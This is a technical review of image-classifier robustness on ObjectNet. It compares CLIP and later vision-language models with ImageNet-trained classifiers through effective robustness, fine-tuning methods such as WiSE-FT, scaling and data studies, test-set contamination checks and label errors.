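Across 78 ordinary ImageNet-trained models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, a linear fit on ImageNet accuracy explained about 95% of the variation in ObjectNet accuracy on this scale (r² = 0.95). This agrees with the 2019 result, in which six years of new architectures raised both scores roughly together.

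Effective robustness is the number of points by which a model beats the line's prediction. If x is a model's ImageNet accuracy and y its ObjectNet accuracy, then

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

effective robustness = y − β(x).

Here expit is the inverse of logit, and w and b are the slope and intercept of the line through the ordinary models.

Effective robustness can rank models differently than the accuracy drop does, as a made-up example shows. Suppose w = 1 and b = −ln 6, so that every ordinary model's ratio of right to wrong answers on ObjectNet is one-sixth of its ratio on ImageNet. Model A scores 75% on ImageNet, a ratio of 3, so its predicted ratio on ObjectNet is 0.5, or 33% accuracy. If it scores 35%, its effective robustness is about +2 points. Model B scores 90% on ImageNet, a ratio of 9, so its predicted ratio is 1.5, or 60%. If it scores 58%, its effective robustness is −2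 points. Model B has the higher ObjectNet score and the smaller drop (32 points against 40), but it does slightly worse than its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

A technique could also raise effective robustness just by making a model less accurate on ImageNet, which lowers its predicted accuracy on the shifted test set. Taori and colleagues therefore track relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test set, and consider a technique useful only if it improves both.

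Few techniques made models more accurate on natural photographs than their ImageNet accuracy predicted. The 204 models tested included 86 built or trained specifically to be robust, for example with distorted training images, and most of these stayed close to the prediction. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several test sets, and it did not always help. Three well-known models trained this way beat the prediction by 1.1 to 2.1 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million JFT images fell 0.23 points short.

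### How far above the line is CLIP?

Radford and colleagues compared their largest CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%. On ObjectNet, the ResNet scored 32.6% and CLIP scored 72.3%. ResNet-101 is an ordinary ImageNet classifier and should lie near the line, so the 39.7-point difference is a fair estimate of CLIP's effective robustness on ObjectNet.

The test settings probably inflate CLIP's lead somewhat. CLIP's score drops to 70.0% with ImageNet's class names, and it is unclear how many classes the ResNet could choose from. If the ResNet had all 1,000, limiting it to 113 might have raised its score to about 43%, judging by the effect on ResNet-50. CLIP would still be nearly 30 points ahead. Memorised test images can't explain the lead either, because ObjectNet's photographs are newer than CLIP's training set.

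The best-known claim from this comparison is that CLIP shrinks the "robustness gap", the distance between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on shifted images, by up to 75%. That figure is an average over seven very different test sets. CLIP led the ResNet-101 by only 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, which carefully repeats ImageNet's collection process. It led by 74.4 points on ImageNet-A, but those photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong, so the ResNet-101 was bound to do badly. ObjectNet is a fairer test because its images were not chosen by looking at a model's mistakes.

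For ObjectNet alone, the published scores give a gap of 43.6 points for the ResNet and 3.9 for CLIP, a reduction of 91%. This overstates the reduction because the ImageNet score covers all 1,000 classes. If a 113-class list improved every score except CLIP's ObjectNet score by the same factor as for ResNet-50, both models would reach about 83% on ImageNet. The gaps would then be about 40 and 11 points, a reduction of 72%. The reduction on ObjectNet is therefore probably between 70% and 90%.

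### What happens when CLIP trains on ImageNet?

Radford and colleagues used ImageNet's labelled training images to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on CLIP's fixed image vectors. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they equate to roughly three years of progress in the field, but ObjectNet accuracy fell by 3.8 points. The only clear gain on a shifted test set was 5.8 points, on ImageNetV2.

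Training on less ImageNet data had a smaller effect. With 16 labelled images per class, the probe matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but did worse on average across the seven shifted test sets. The probe's advantage over ordinary classifiers shrank as the number of images grew, and almost vanished with the full training set.

Radford and colleagues say they have no confident explanation for this, but they raise the possibility that the new classifier learns to rely on patterns that are useful only in ImageNet's photographs, such as a dining room behind a chair.

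Fine-tuning the whole network does more damage. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, repeated the experiment with the same CLIP model and ImageNet's class names. Full fine-tuning brought the model to 86.2% on ImageNet but lowered its ObjectNet accuracy from 69.1% to 63.3%. Such a loss is easy to miss from the ImageNet score alone. In tests on a smaller CLIP model, two runs with different learning rates (the size of each training update to the parameters) finished 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but up to 8 points apart on shifted images.

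Their remedy, called WiSE-FT, is very simple. They keep a copy of the original model and average it with the fine-tuned one, parameter by parameter:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁,

where θ₀ stands for the original parameters, θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, and α for the weight given to fine-tuning. Averaging two separately trained networks normally produces a useless one. Here it works, probably because fine-tuning started from the original model and did not move far from it. With α = 0.5, the averaged model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 71.1% on ObjectNet, better than both of its parents on both tests.

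The last two columns below are a rough calculation, not published results. They assume that ResNet-101 is typical and that the line has a slope of 1, so an ordinary model's ratio of right to wrong answers is 6.6 times smaller on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. This rule predicts 42% accuracy on ObjectNet for PNASNet-5L, within the 38 to 43% range implied by the 2019 results.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ObjectNet score predicted by the line | Approximate effective robustness |
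|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 69.1% | 33% | 36 points |
| Linear probe | 85.2% | 67.2% | 47% | 21 points |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 63.3% | 49% | 15 points |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 71.1% | 50% | 21 points |

WiSE-FT is the best of the three ways to adapt the model because it is the only one that doesn't lower ObjectNet accuracy, which is what "robust fine-tuning" means in this case. But it gains 10 points on ImageNet and only 2 on ObjectNet, while an ordinary classifier that improved as much on ImageNet would have gained about 17 points on ObjectNet. Its effective robustness is therefore still well below the zero-shot model's.

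The choice of α matters less than one might expect. The best results were 87.1% on ImageNet and 72.1% on ObjectNet, but the team used a different α for each and chose both values by looking at the test scores. Averaging only the final classifier gave 70.7% on ObjectNet.

Wortsman and colleagues also studied why the mixture works, using the simpler case where only the classifier changes. The zero-shot and fine-tuned models often make different mistakes. The fine-tuned model is more confident on ImageNet, while the zero-shot model is more confident on most of the shifted sets, so when they disagree, the mixture tends to follow the model better suited to the photograph. The method also helped BASIC, ALIGN and a classifier trained on JFT, so it isn't specific to CLIP.

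Later work changes the training. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) uses the outputs of a WiSE-FT model to guide another round of fine-tuning. This worked considerably better than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than the paper's own method, especially on shifted images.

### Is ImageNet a fair yardstick?

The argument so far assumes that ImageNet accuracy is a good measure of a model's general accuracy. That may be true for models trained on ImageNet, but CLIP learned from captioned web pictures, which differ somewhat from ImageNet's, so its ImageNet score may understate its general accuracy. The line would then predict too low an ObjectNet accuracy for CLIP, and CLIP would look robust partly for that reason.

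Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of baseline accuracy test can change which models look more robust. They trained ordinary classifiers on ImageNet and small CLIP-style models on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, and tested all of them on ImageNetV2. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when judged against their ImageNet accuracy, while the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when judged against their accuracy on held-out YFCC photographs.

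Their solution is to predict the shifted score from two ordinary test sets at once, one for each kind of training data. If x₁ and x₂ are a model's accuracies on the two sets, the prediction is

β(x₁, x₂) = expit(w₁ · logit(x₁) + w₂ · logit(x₂) + b),

and effective robustness is again the actual accuracy minus the prediction. The captioned photographs have no class labels, so the team made labels automatically by matching captions with ImageNet's class names.

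On ObjectNet, the correction removed most of the difference between the groups. One comparison used CLIP-style models trained on 15 million image-caption pairs from LAION, an open collection drawn from the web. With ImageNet as the only yardstick, the LAION models averaged 4.24 points above a line fitted to all the models and the ImageNet-trained models averaged 1.90 points below it, so the LAION models led by about 6 points. With both yardsticks, the two groups averaged 1.77 and 1.14 points above the fit, a lead of 0.6 points. The YFCC models' lead shrank from 4.3 points to 0.5.

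Adding a second yardstick almost always improves the fit to the models used to make it, so models that Shi and colleagues left out of the fit provide better evidence. Existing OpenCLIP models trained on LAION beat the one-yardstick prediction for ObjectNet by 6.94 points but fell 1.35 points short of the two-yardstick prediction. The exception was SLIP, which combines CLIP's training with a method that learns from altered copies of the same image, and which still beat the two-yardstick prediction by 5.02 points. The altered copies may change what counts as SLIP's training data, and the team drew no firm conclusion.

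Fine-tuning also reduced robustness on the corrected measure. CLIP-style models trained on LAION and then fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 4.07 points lower on ObjectNet than predicted from one accuracy test, and 2.26 points lower than predicted from two. WiSE-FT reduced the second gap, which is the corrected one, to about zero.

We can't say directly how much this takes away from CLIP's 40 points, because the method needs a test set drawn from each model's training data, and OpenAI has never released CLIP's training data. The models in the fit were also much smaller than CLIP, with 15 million training pairs instead of 400 million. The line was fitted to the CLIP-style models as well as the ordinary ones, which makes every deviation from it smaller. The correction also works less well on ObjectNet than on some other test sets. In the LAION comparison, it raised r² from 0.849 to 0.906 on ObjectNet,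 but from 0.216 to 0.982 on ImageNet-R. The ImageNet-trained models still varied by about 4 points around the ObjectNet prediction, which is more than the differences at issue.

I think the objection is right about the cause but much less convincing as a reason to discount the scores. It suggests that models trained on images and captions handle odd photographs no better than we'd expect from their accuracy on a wider range of ordinary ones. But an app that has to recognise a chair lying on its side will still be right more than twice as often with CLIP as with the ResNet. Accuracy on a wide range of images is arguably what people wanted from robustness.

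Shi and colleagues also mention that ObjectNet may no longer be much of a shift for a model trained on a large part of the web. A photograph of a mug in a washroom is unusual in ImageNet, but probably not among hundreds of millions of web pictures.

Among later studies, only *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) responds to this directly, and it does so briefly. It accepts that no group of models stands out when YFCC is the starting point, but keeps ImageNet as the reference because CLIP's advantage appears there. This chooses a different question more than it rebuts the point. The paper also adds a simpler measure, the share of ImageNet accuracy that a model keeps on shifted images. On ObjectNet, the scores above give 95% for CLIP and 43% for ResNet-101. Averaged over five shifted datasets, including ObjectNet, the paper's fine-tuned CLIP models kept a smaller share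 than the zero-shot versions but a larger share than classifiers trained only on ImageNet.

They also found that in many zero-shot CLIP models, a few of the numbers in an image's vector are far larger than the rest. None of the non-robust models had these outliers, and they faded when the team fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet. This is only a correlation, but it is some evidence that the difference between robust and non-robust models doesn't depend only on how robustness is measured.

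### Have newer models moved further above the line?

The rough rule used in the table above gives a tentative answer for later models. LAION's *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* lists 78.0% on ImageNet and 69.7% on ObjectNet for OpenCLIP H/14, and 80.1% and 73.0% for the larger G/14. Both models' ObjectNet accuracies are about 35 points above the rule's prediction, as is BASIC's. SigLIP 2 and PEcore G are 41 or 42 points above it, close to the original CLIP's 40.

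Effective robustness, measured in points, has hardly changed since 2021, although the best ObjectNet score has risen by 16 points. This is partly because there is less room left above the prediction. The line predicts 47% for PEcore G, so even a perfect score would be only 53 points higher. The newer model is clearly more robust if we instead compare ratios of right to wrong answers. PEcore G's ratio is about 8.5 times what the line predicts, and CLIP's is about 5.4 times.

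In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) measured effective robustness separately for each kind of difficulty, using ImageNet-X's labels for pose, background and other factors. They compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 other models. Given their overall accuracy, the CLIP models did better than expected on six of ten factors, including texture, shape and objects that look smaller than usual. They did no better than expected on unusual backgrounds, and worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects.

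This result casts some doubt on the idea that CLIP did well on ObjectNet by learning to handle rotation and background. It may not carry over to poses as odd as ObjectNet's, but it fits the view that much of ObjectNet's original difficulty came from other things, such as small objects and unusual specimens. Tu and colleagues found that models trained on OpenAI's data handled pose and background better than those trained on LAION's, while the LAION-trained models did better on shape.

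## Did the gain come from more data, larger models, language or better training?

The gain came mostly from varied web photographs and from networks large enough to learn from them. Captions helped mainly by making such photographs easier to collect, since models trained on the same images with and without captions are about equally robust. With better training methods, encoders with one or two billion parameters now match one with 22 billion. No study appears to have varied all four factors on ObjectNet, so it is hard to say exactly how much each contributed. Copies of the test photographs in the training data probably explain very little of the gain.

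### Do captions make a model more robust?

CLIP was trained on about 300 times as many images as the classifiers of 2019, from a much wider range of sources, and it learned by matching images with captions instead of predicting labels. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They judged each by effective robustness, a model's accuracy beyond what its ImageNet score predicts.

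To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed photographs with both captions and reliable labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, where the people who posted them had written titles, descriptions and tags. The researchers recovered this text for 463,622 ImageNet training images and called the result ImageNet-Captions. The text includes the class name for 94% of the images. They trained one model to match these images with their captions, as CLIP does, and another to predict the labels of the same images. Both models used the same version of ResNet-50 as their image encoder.

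The caption model scored 9.1% on ObjectNet and the classifier 15.8%. But the caption model was also much worse on ImageNet, presumably because Flickr descriptions identify an image's class less reliably than labels do. Fang and colleagues also trained classifiers on part of the images, which allows a fair comparison between models with similar ImageNet accuracy.

| Training on ImageNet-Captions | Share of images | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
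|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 30% | 29.3% | 6.0% |
| Captions | 100% | 31.5% | 9.1% |
| Labels | 40% | 33.8% | 7.9% |
| Captions, with OpenAI's finished text encoder | 100% | 38.3% | 11.6% |
| Labels | 60% | 41.2% | 11.2% |
| Labels | 100% | 48.7% | 15.8% |
| "A photo of a {label}" as every caption | 100% | 50.5% | 13.9% |

A classifier with the caption model's ImageNet accuracy would score about 7% on ObjectNet, judging by the classifiers with slightly lower and higher ImageNet accuracy. The caption model scores about 2 points higher. The gap is similar when both kinds of model train on fewer images, so it is probably not due to chance.

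The gain from captions is also small. Captions raise the ratio of right to wrong answers on ObjectNet by about a third, while the largest CLIP model's ratio is 5.4 times what one would expect from ordinary classifiers. Fang and colleagues concluded that caption models and classifiers follow roughly the same trend, which seems fair. The 2-point gain could even come from how the models were tested, because the caption model answers by comparing class names and the classifier has a fixed list of outputs.

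Because 464,000 captions may be too few to learn language from, Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text encoder from OpenAI's trained CLIP model, which had already learned from 400 million captions. This raised accuracy on both tests but added no effective robustness. When every image had the caption "A photo of a {label}", the model scored slightly below the classifiers on ObjectNet, so matching images to captions does not add robustness by itself either.

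Captions might matter more for photographs that are more varied than ImageNet's. To test this, Fang and colleagues started with an encoder trained on the captioned Flickr photographs in YFCC-15M, but without the captions. The training method, SimCLR, teaches a network to give similar vectors to differently altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images with exactly one match, and trained the encoder on them as an ordinary classifier.

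This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets. CLIP's method, using all 15 million captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The captions still supplied the labels, but replacing the text encoder with a simple word search kept nearly all the robustness.

The wording of the test sentences doesn't explain CLIP's robustness either. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred combinations of phrasings and class names on an already trained CLIP model. Some raised its effective robustness, but only by lowering its accuracy, as mixing its answers with random guesses would have done.

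### Can an image encoder do without captions?

Google's LiT models support the same conclusion at much higher accuracy. The 22-billion-parameter version came within a point of PEcore G on ObjectNet, although its image encoder was trained on labelled images and never on captions. The text encoder was trained on billions of captions to connect pictures with names.

Encoders that learn from images alone, such as Meta's DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, are harder to compare because they need an added classifier to label images. Bolya and colleagues report that such a classifier scores 86.5% on ImageNet with DINOv2's outputs and 89.5% with PEcore G's. This 3-point gap is small given that DINOv2 learned from 145 million images and PEcore G from 5.4 billion.

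That comparison is weak evidence about ObjectNet performance, though, because models with similar ImageNet scores can differ by 40 points on ObjectNet. Training a classifier on ImageNet can also reduce robustness, as it did for CLIP. The relevant comparison for DINOv3 is between its ObjectNet score and that of a caption-trained encoder with the same kind of classifier.

Learning from images alone doesn't make up for a narrow choice of images. Fang and colleagues tested three such methods, trained only on ImageNet, and found little or no effective robustness. A fourth, MAE, hides parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. It was more robust than the other three but still far less robust than CLIP, and Fang and colleagues leave open why it did better than the three.

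### More photographs, or different ones?

Fang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training on smaller random samples of a dataset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. Their own classifiers behaved similarly. Training on all of ImageNet-Captions instead of a tenth of it raised ObjectNet accuracy from 3.0% to 15.8%, but ImageNet accuracy also rose, from 12.9% to 48.7%. Adding photographs of the same kind moves a model up the line that ordinary classifiers follow, though a more varied source can move it above that line.

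This distinction helps to explain why ALIGN scored the same as CLIP on ObjectNet despite having more than four times as many training pairs. Extra pairs help less if they resemble those the model has already trained on. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed duplicates and very similar images from LAION-400M, an open set of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web, which cut it to 200 million. A small CLIP model trained on the remaining pairs scored 44.8% on ObjectNet, compared with 43.9% for the same network trained on the full set.

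Adding about 1.1 million ImageNet training images, captioned with their class names, raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.5 points but lowered ObjectNet accuracy by 0.8. These photographs are mostly the kind that misled the 2019 models, so it makes sense that they did not help on ObjectNet.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found a set of 100 million pairs that roughly matched the 200 million in overall accuracy. They chose it by keeping the images most similar to six test sets based on ImageNet's classes, which wouldn't be a fair way to build a general dataset. The result shows that much of a web crawl is irrelevant to these tests, but 100 million pairs may not be enough for other purposes.

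The choice of image-text pairs may also matter among the strongest models. DFN-H+ and PEcore L each trained on about 5 billion pairs. DFN-H+ scores higher on ImageNet (84.3% against 83.5%) but lower on ObjectNet (79.6% against 84.7%), even though its encoder is about twice as large. Their training methods also differed, so the data may not be the cause.

### What did BASIC's larger scale add?

Pham and colleagues increased the data, model size and batch size together to build BASIC. They used almost four times as many image-text pairs as ALIGN and 16 times as many as CLIP. Their model had 3 billion parameters, 3.75 times as many as the earlier models, and needed eight times as much computation per example. Their batch of 65,536 pairs was twice CLIP's and four times ALIGN's. ObjectNet accuracy rose by 10 points, but the result can't show how much each increase contributed.

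Batch size has the least obvious effect. In CLIP's method, every other caption in the batch serves as a wrong answer, so with a larger batch the model must rule out more captions for each image, including some that nearly fit. Pham and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that larger batches shrink the gap between a model's performance on its training pairs and on new ones.

Large batches are hard to run because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the batch size, to about 4.3 billion for 65,536 pairs. Splitting the batch into smaller ones, as in ordinary training, would leave each example with far fewer wrong answers to compare against. One of the team's solutions was to calculate the full table of similarities first and discard the intermediate results, which take up most of the memory. The computer then recalculates them piece by piece as it updates the model.

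A more recent experiment also suggests that batch size matters, at least on ImageNet. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) trained small CLIP models with batches of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 pairs, using the same total computation for each. ImageNet accuracy rose with batch size. These batches are far smaller than BASIC's, so the benefit of going from 32,768 to 65,536 pairs could be quite different.

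### How much did larger models add?

The clearest evidence that larger models helped comes from OpenAI's CLIP models, which all learned from the same 400 million image-text pairs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list 44.1% on ObjectNet for a small model, ViT-B/32. The largest scored 72.3%, or 66.3% in Taesiri and colleagues' test with smaller input images. The gap is 22 to 28 points, although differences in class names and other test settings may account for a few of them.

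Some of this comes from patch size rather than the number of parameters. ViT-B/32 cuts a 224-pixel image into 49 square patches, each 32 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector. The larger model uses 14-pixel patches, which gives 256. A mug that fills a tenth of the picture covers about five patches in the small model and 26 in the larger one, so the small model gets much less detail about the mug. Patch size probably matters more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, because many ObjectNet objects take up only a small part of the photograph.

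Google's SigLIP 2 offers a cleaner comparison. Two of its versions both take images 384 pixels wide and were trained on 10 billion pairs, but one encoder has 0.3 billion parameters and the other 1.1 billion. They score 84.4% and 88.0% on ObjectNet, so the larger model makes about 23% fewer errors. That is a useful gain, but much smaller than the gain between OpenAI's models.

The OpenCLIP project's scaling study would lead one to expect gains that shrink in this way. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026) reports that the study found a power law linking zero-shot performance to model size, dataset size and the number of training examples. If errors follow a power law, each tenfold increase in scale removes the same share of the remaining errors. Going from 40% errors to 20% then takes the same proportional increase in scale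 as going from 20% to 10%, though it gains twice as many points.

SigLIP 2 and PEcore G have since scored slightly higher on ObjectNet than Google's 22-billion-parameter model, with encoders less than a tenth of its size. Some of their advantage comes from larger input images. PEcore G's are 448 pixels wide instead of 224. If both models cut images into squares of the same size, PEcore G processes about four times as many squares but still needs roughly a third of the larger model's computation per photograph.

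PEcore L beats EVA-CLIP-18B by about a point on images of the same width, even though its encoder is more than 50 times smaller. EVA-CLIP-18B had fewer than half as many training pairs, and PEcore L learned partly from PEcore G. EVA-CLIP-18B's larger encoder evidently didn't make up for these differences.

Extra parameters in the text encoder can even lower accuracy. Char and colleagues trained 30 CLIP models, combining five sizes of image encoder with six sizes of text encoder. For most image encoders, accuracy peaked with a medium-sized text encoder and fell with larger ones, which fitted the training captions too closely. A standard-sized image encoder did slightly better with an 18-million-parameter text encoder than with the usual 63-million-parameter one.

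These results are averages over 30 tasks that include ObjectNet, so the effect on ObjectNet alone is unclear. The models learned from at most 12 million pairs, and the problem may shrink with more data. But Bolya and colleagues used billions of pairs and also saw no benefit from a larger text encoder.

### What did better training add on a fixed budget?

Bolya and colleagues tested training methods while keeping data and computation nearly constant. They began with a standard CLIP model the same size as PEcore L, trained on 2.3 billion image-text pairs with a budget of about 10²¹ calculations, and made one change after another. The table shows the gain in points from each change. The average covers ImageNet, ObjectNet and four other test sets with ImageNet's classes.

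| Change | ImageNet | Average of six test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Start with small images and enlarge them in steps | About 0 | About 0 |
| Double the batch to about 64,000 pairs | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Use a different optimiser and larger training updates | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Finish training on 336-pixel images | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Give the network better information about where each square lies | +0.3 | +0.9 |
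| Let the network learn how to combine the squares into one vector | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Alter the training images more strongly | – | +0.7 |

Changing the image size did not directly improve accuracy, but it halved the computation, which offset the extra computation in later steps. Doubling the batch, for example, also doubled the number of pairs the model processed to 24 billion, so its gain of 1.1 points is not due to batch size alone. The last six changes together added 5.7 points to the average, and the five with an ImageNet figure added 2.1 points on ImageNet. Bolya and colleagues concluded that ImageNet accuracy depends more on data, while robustness also improves with better training.

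Altering the training images raised accuracy most on ObjectNet, by 2.4 points. The alterations were heavy random cropping, changes in brightness and colour, and mirroring. The average across the six test sets rose by 0.7 points, or about 4.2 points in total, so ObjectNet accounts for more than half of the gain. Bolya and colleagues give poor lighting as one reason to vary brightness, and ObjectNet's workers often took their photographs in dim rooms.

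None of these alterations turns an object upside down or on its end. The gain therefore suggests that framing and lighting, as well as rotation, were still lowering the model's accuracy on ObjectNet. The gain also fits the result for SLIP, which seemed to do better on ObjectNet because it was trained on altered copies of images.

Bolya and colleagues also trained three sizes of network with the old and new methods, and the new method's lead on ObjectNet increased with size. They then tried training for a third, two thirds and all of the usual time, and accuracy on most test sets was still rising steadily at the end. Longer training may therefore explain part of the 12-point difference between PEcore L and the CLIP model of the same size, since PEcore L processed 58 billion pairs in training, counting repeats, and CLIP processed about 13 billion.

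Google's two generations of SigLIP show a similar effect. Both used the same encoder sizes and image resolutions, and both trained on 10 billion image-text pairs. On ObjectNet, SigLIP 2 scores 2.9 points higher than the original in the small version and 3.5 points higher in the medium one. On ImageNet, the gains are 2.0 points and 1.0 point. SigLIP 2's extra training tasks, such as writing captions, therefore seem to help more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

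Replacing CLIP's matching procedure has had a smaller effect. Kuhn and colleagues trained the same image encoder on the same 92 million image-caption pairs with CLIP's procedure, with SigLIP's, and with a new one that never shows the model a wrong caption. They then tested the models on ImageNet-9, using images of objects pasted onto backgrounds from other classes. Accuracy fell by 17.2 points with the new procedure, 18.7 with CLIP's and 18.1 with SigLIP's, so the new procedure may make the model rely slightly less on backgrounds.

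### Why did videos help with photographs?

Training on 22 million videos in the last stage raised PEcore G's ObjectNet accuracy by 1.1 points. That is a large gain for so little data, since the model had already processed about 4,000 times as many image-caption pairs. In a separate test, Bolya and colleagues increased the number of videos from zero to 17 million. ObjectNet accuracy rose throughout, gaining 1.1 points in total, while ImageNet accuracy gained at most 0.5 points and stopped improving after about 7 million videos.

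The captions took a lot of work. One AI model described each video, another described individual frames, and a third combined these descriptions with the video's own title and text. Bolya and colleagues also trained an earlier version of the model with parts of this text left out:

| Text used with the videos | ObjectNet |
|---|---|
| No videos | 85.8% |
| Title and description only | 87.1% |
| Title, description and generated video caption | 86.8% |
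| All of these plus frame captions | 87.5% |

Fine-tuning on videos with their original titles and descriptions produced most of the gain on ObjectNet, so the videos themselves probably matter more than the elaborate captions. The captions helped much more with searching for images by text than with ObjectNet. Fine-tuning on the same number of still frames would show whether the model benefits from motion or just from a different source of pictures.

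### Had the models already seen the test photographs?

Radford and colleagues could rule out copies of ObjectNet's photographs in CLIP's training data because that data is older than ObjectNet. The same reasoning doesn't apply to later web crawls. LAION-400M dates from 2021, two years after ObjectNet's release, and PEcore's public data is more recent still. The BASIC team screened its training data for close copies.

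A weaker form of the problem involves training images that are unusually similar to the test images without being copies. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspected that such images explained much of CLIP's success. They found each test image's closest match in the training set by comparing the vectors that an existing CLIP model produced for the images. Models were more accurate on test images with closer matches, including those in ObjectNet. This pattern doesn't prove that the close matches caused the right answers, because a clear picture of a common object is both easy to recognise and likely to have many lookalikes online.

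To test the cause directly, they removed the lookalikes and trained new models. They used ImageNet as the standard for how similar a training image may be. If t is a test image and s measures similarity, they removed a LAION image x whenever

s(t, x) > max s(t, z), taken over all ImageNet training images z.

After this step, no image in the training set is closer to an ObjectNet photograph than that photograph's closest match in ImageNet. A copy of an ObjectNet photograph would almost certainly exceed this limit, so the method should remove copies as well as lookalikes. The team trained a small CLIP model from scratch on each version of the data, with ImageNet's images included.

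| Images removed from the training set | Number removed | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66% | 43.99% |
| Too similar to ObjectNet | 266,025 | 68.75% | 43.73% |
| Too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 68.34% | 44.12% |
| Too similar to any of six test sets | 12,352,759 | 68.05% | 44.39% |

Removing images similar to ObjectNet from the training data lowered the model's ObjectNet score by 0.26 points, less than the sampling error of about 0.4. Models trained without images similar to other test sets scored between 44.1% and 45.3% on ObjectNet, so separate training runs evidently differ by about a point. The model trained without the ObjectNet-like images scored lowest, about a point below the average of the others. Those images may therefore have helped a little, but they can't explain a lead of tens of points over ordinary classifiers.

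The procedure can detect an effect. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, fell from 50.2% to 44.8% after the team removed the training images most similar to it. Many images exceeded the similarity limit because LAION has many drawings like these and ImageNet has few. For ObjectNet, only 0.13% of the training images exceeded the limit.

That small number is relevant to Shi and colleagues' suggestion that ObjectNet is no longer unusual for a model trained on web data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found no significant difference between LAION and ImageNet in how closely their nearest images resemble ObjectNet's. But the closest match alone doesn't show how many fairly similar pictures each dataset contains. LAION could contain thousands of photos of mugs at odd angles where ImageNet has a few, and the removal would leave nearly all of them in place.

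The experiment was also limited to a small model, and larger ones can memorise more of their training data. It covered only LAION, so it can't rule out copies in the newer and larger datasets behind the best scores. The methods used for LAION and BASIC compare whole images and don't depend on ObjectNet's red border. It is unclear whether anyone has searched a web dataset for that border. Such a search would work best on full-sized files, because many datasets store images shrunk enough to blur the border.

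## What do the strongest models still get wrong?

PEcore G, which has the highest published ObjectNet score, gets 11.8% of the overlap photographs wrong, or about 2,190 images. With all 313 classes to choose from, it gets 21% wrong, or about 10,500 images. Some of these errors probably come from faults in the test, such as wrong labels, and the rest are real failures to recognise the object. Nobody appears to have sorted them by cause. The best clue is that older CLIP models did much worse on photographs that people needed longer to recognise.

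| Possible source of error | What researchers have measured on ObjectNet |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Examples, and a rough limit from one small sample |
| Classes that overlap or look alike | Examples only |
| Photographs that people can't recognise | Very few in a sample chosen for clarity |
| Other objects in the picture | The effect of cropping, for models up to CLIP |
| Rotation, viewpoint and background | Only the 2019 breakdown for ResNet-152 |
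| Dim light, blur, hands and odd specimens | Examples only |

### How many labels are wrong?

Borji found wrong labels while drawing boxes around ObjectNet's objects, and he lists a pillow, a skirt and a tray as examples. He doesn't say how many he found, so his work gives no error rate.

Barbu and colleagues report that workers either did the task correctly almost every time or got nearly every photograph wrong. A picture that is hard to make out therefore probably shows the right object if it came from a reliable worker. This is a good argument against cheating, but a weaker one against honest disagreement about names. A worker who calls every large dishcloth a bath towel is consistent, and a lenient checker might accept the pictures.

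The closest estimate of how many ObjectNet labels are wrong comes from Mayo and colleagues, who briefly showed people 2,500 photographs from the dataset and later dropped 85 of them (3.4%). Some had wrong labels, but others were badly cropped, unrecognisable or shown twice to the same person, so wrong labels make up an unknown part of the 3.4%. The rate of wrong labels in the full dataset could still be higher than 3.4%, because the team had picked photographs in which the object was centred and clear after cropping.

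PEcore G would get nearly nine in ten of the mislabelled photographs right if their labels were correct, so each 1% of wrong labels lowers its measured accuracy by about 0.9 points. If all 85 photographs had wrong labels and the rate held across the dataset, the loss would be about 3 points, or a quarter of PEcore G's errors on the overlap classes. The true share is probably smaller.

### How many errors involve similar classes?

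Borji also lists groups of classes that are easy to confuse:

- bath towels, bed sheets and dishrags
- sandals, running shoes and men's dress shoes
- T-shirts, dresses, sweaters, suit jackets and skirts
- rulers, spatulas, pens and matches
- padlocks and combination locks
- envelopes and letters

The groups cause different kinds of error. A close-up of a crumpled towel gives no sense of scale, so even a careful person may be unable to tell a bath towel from a dishrag. A combination padlock belongs to both lock classes, and the test accepts only one answer. But a ruler and a spatula look alike only from certain angles or at a distance, so a model that confuses them has made a real mistake. The last group shouldn't matter much, because ObjectNet has no class for letters.

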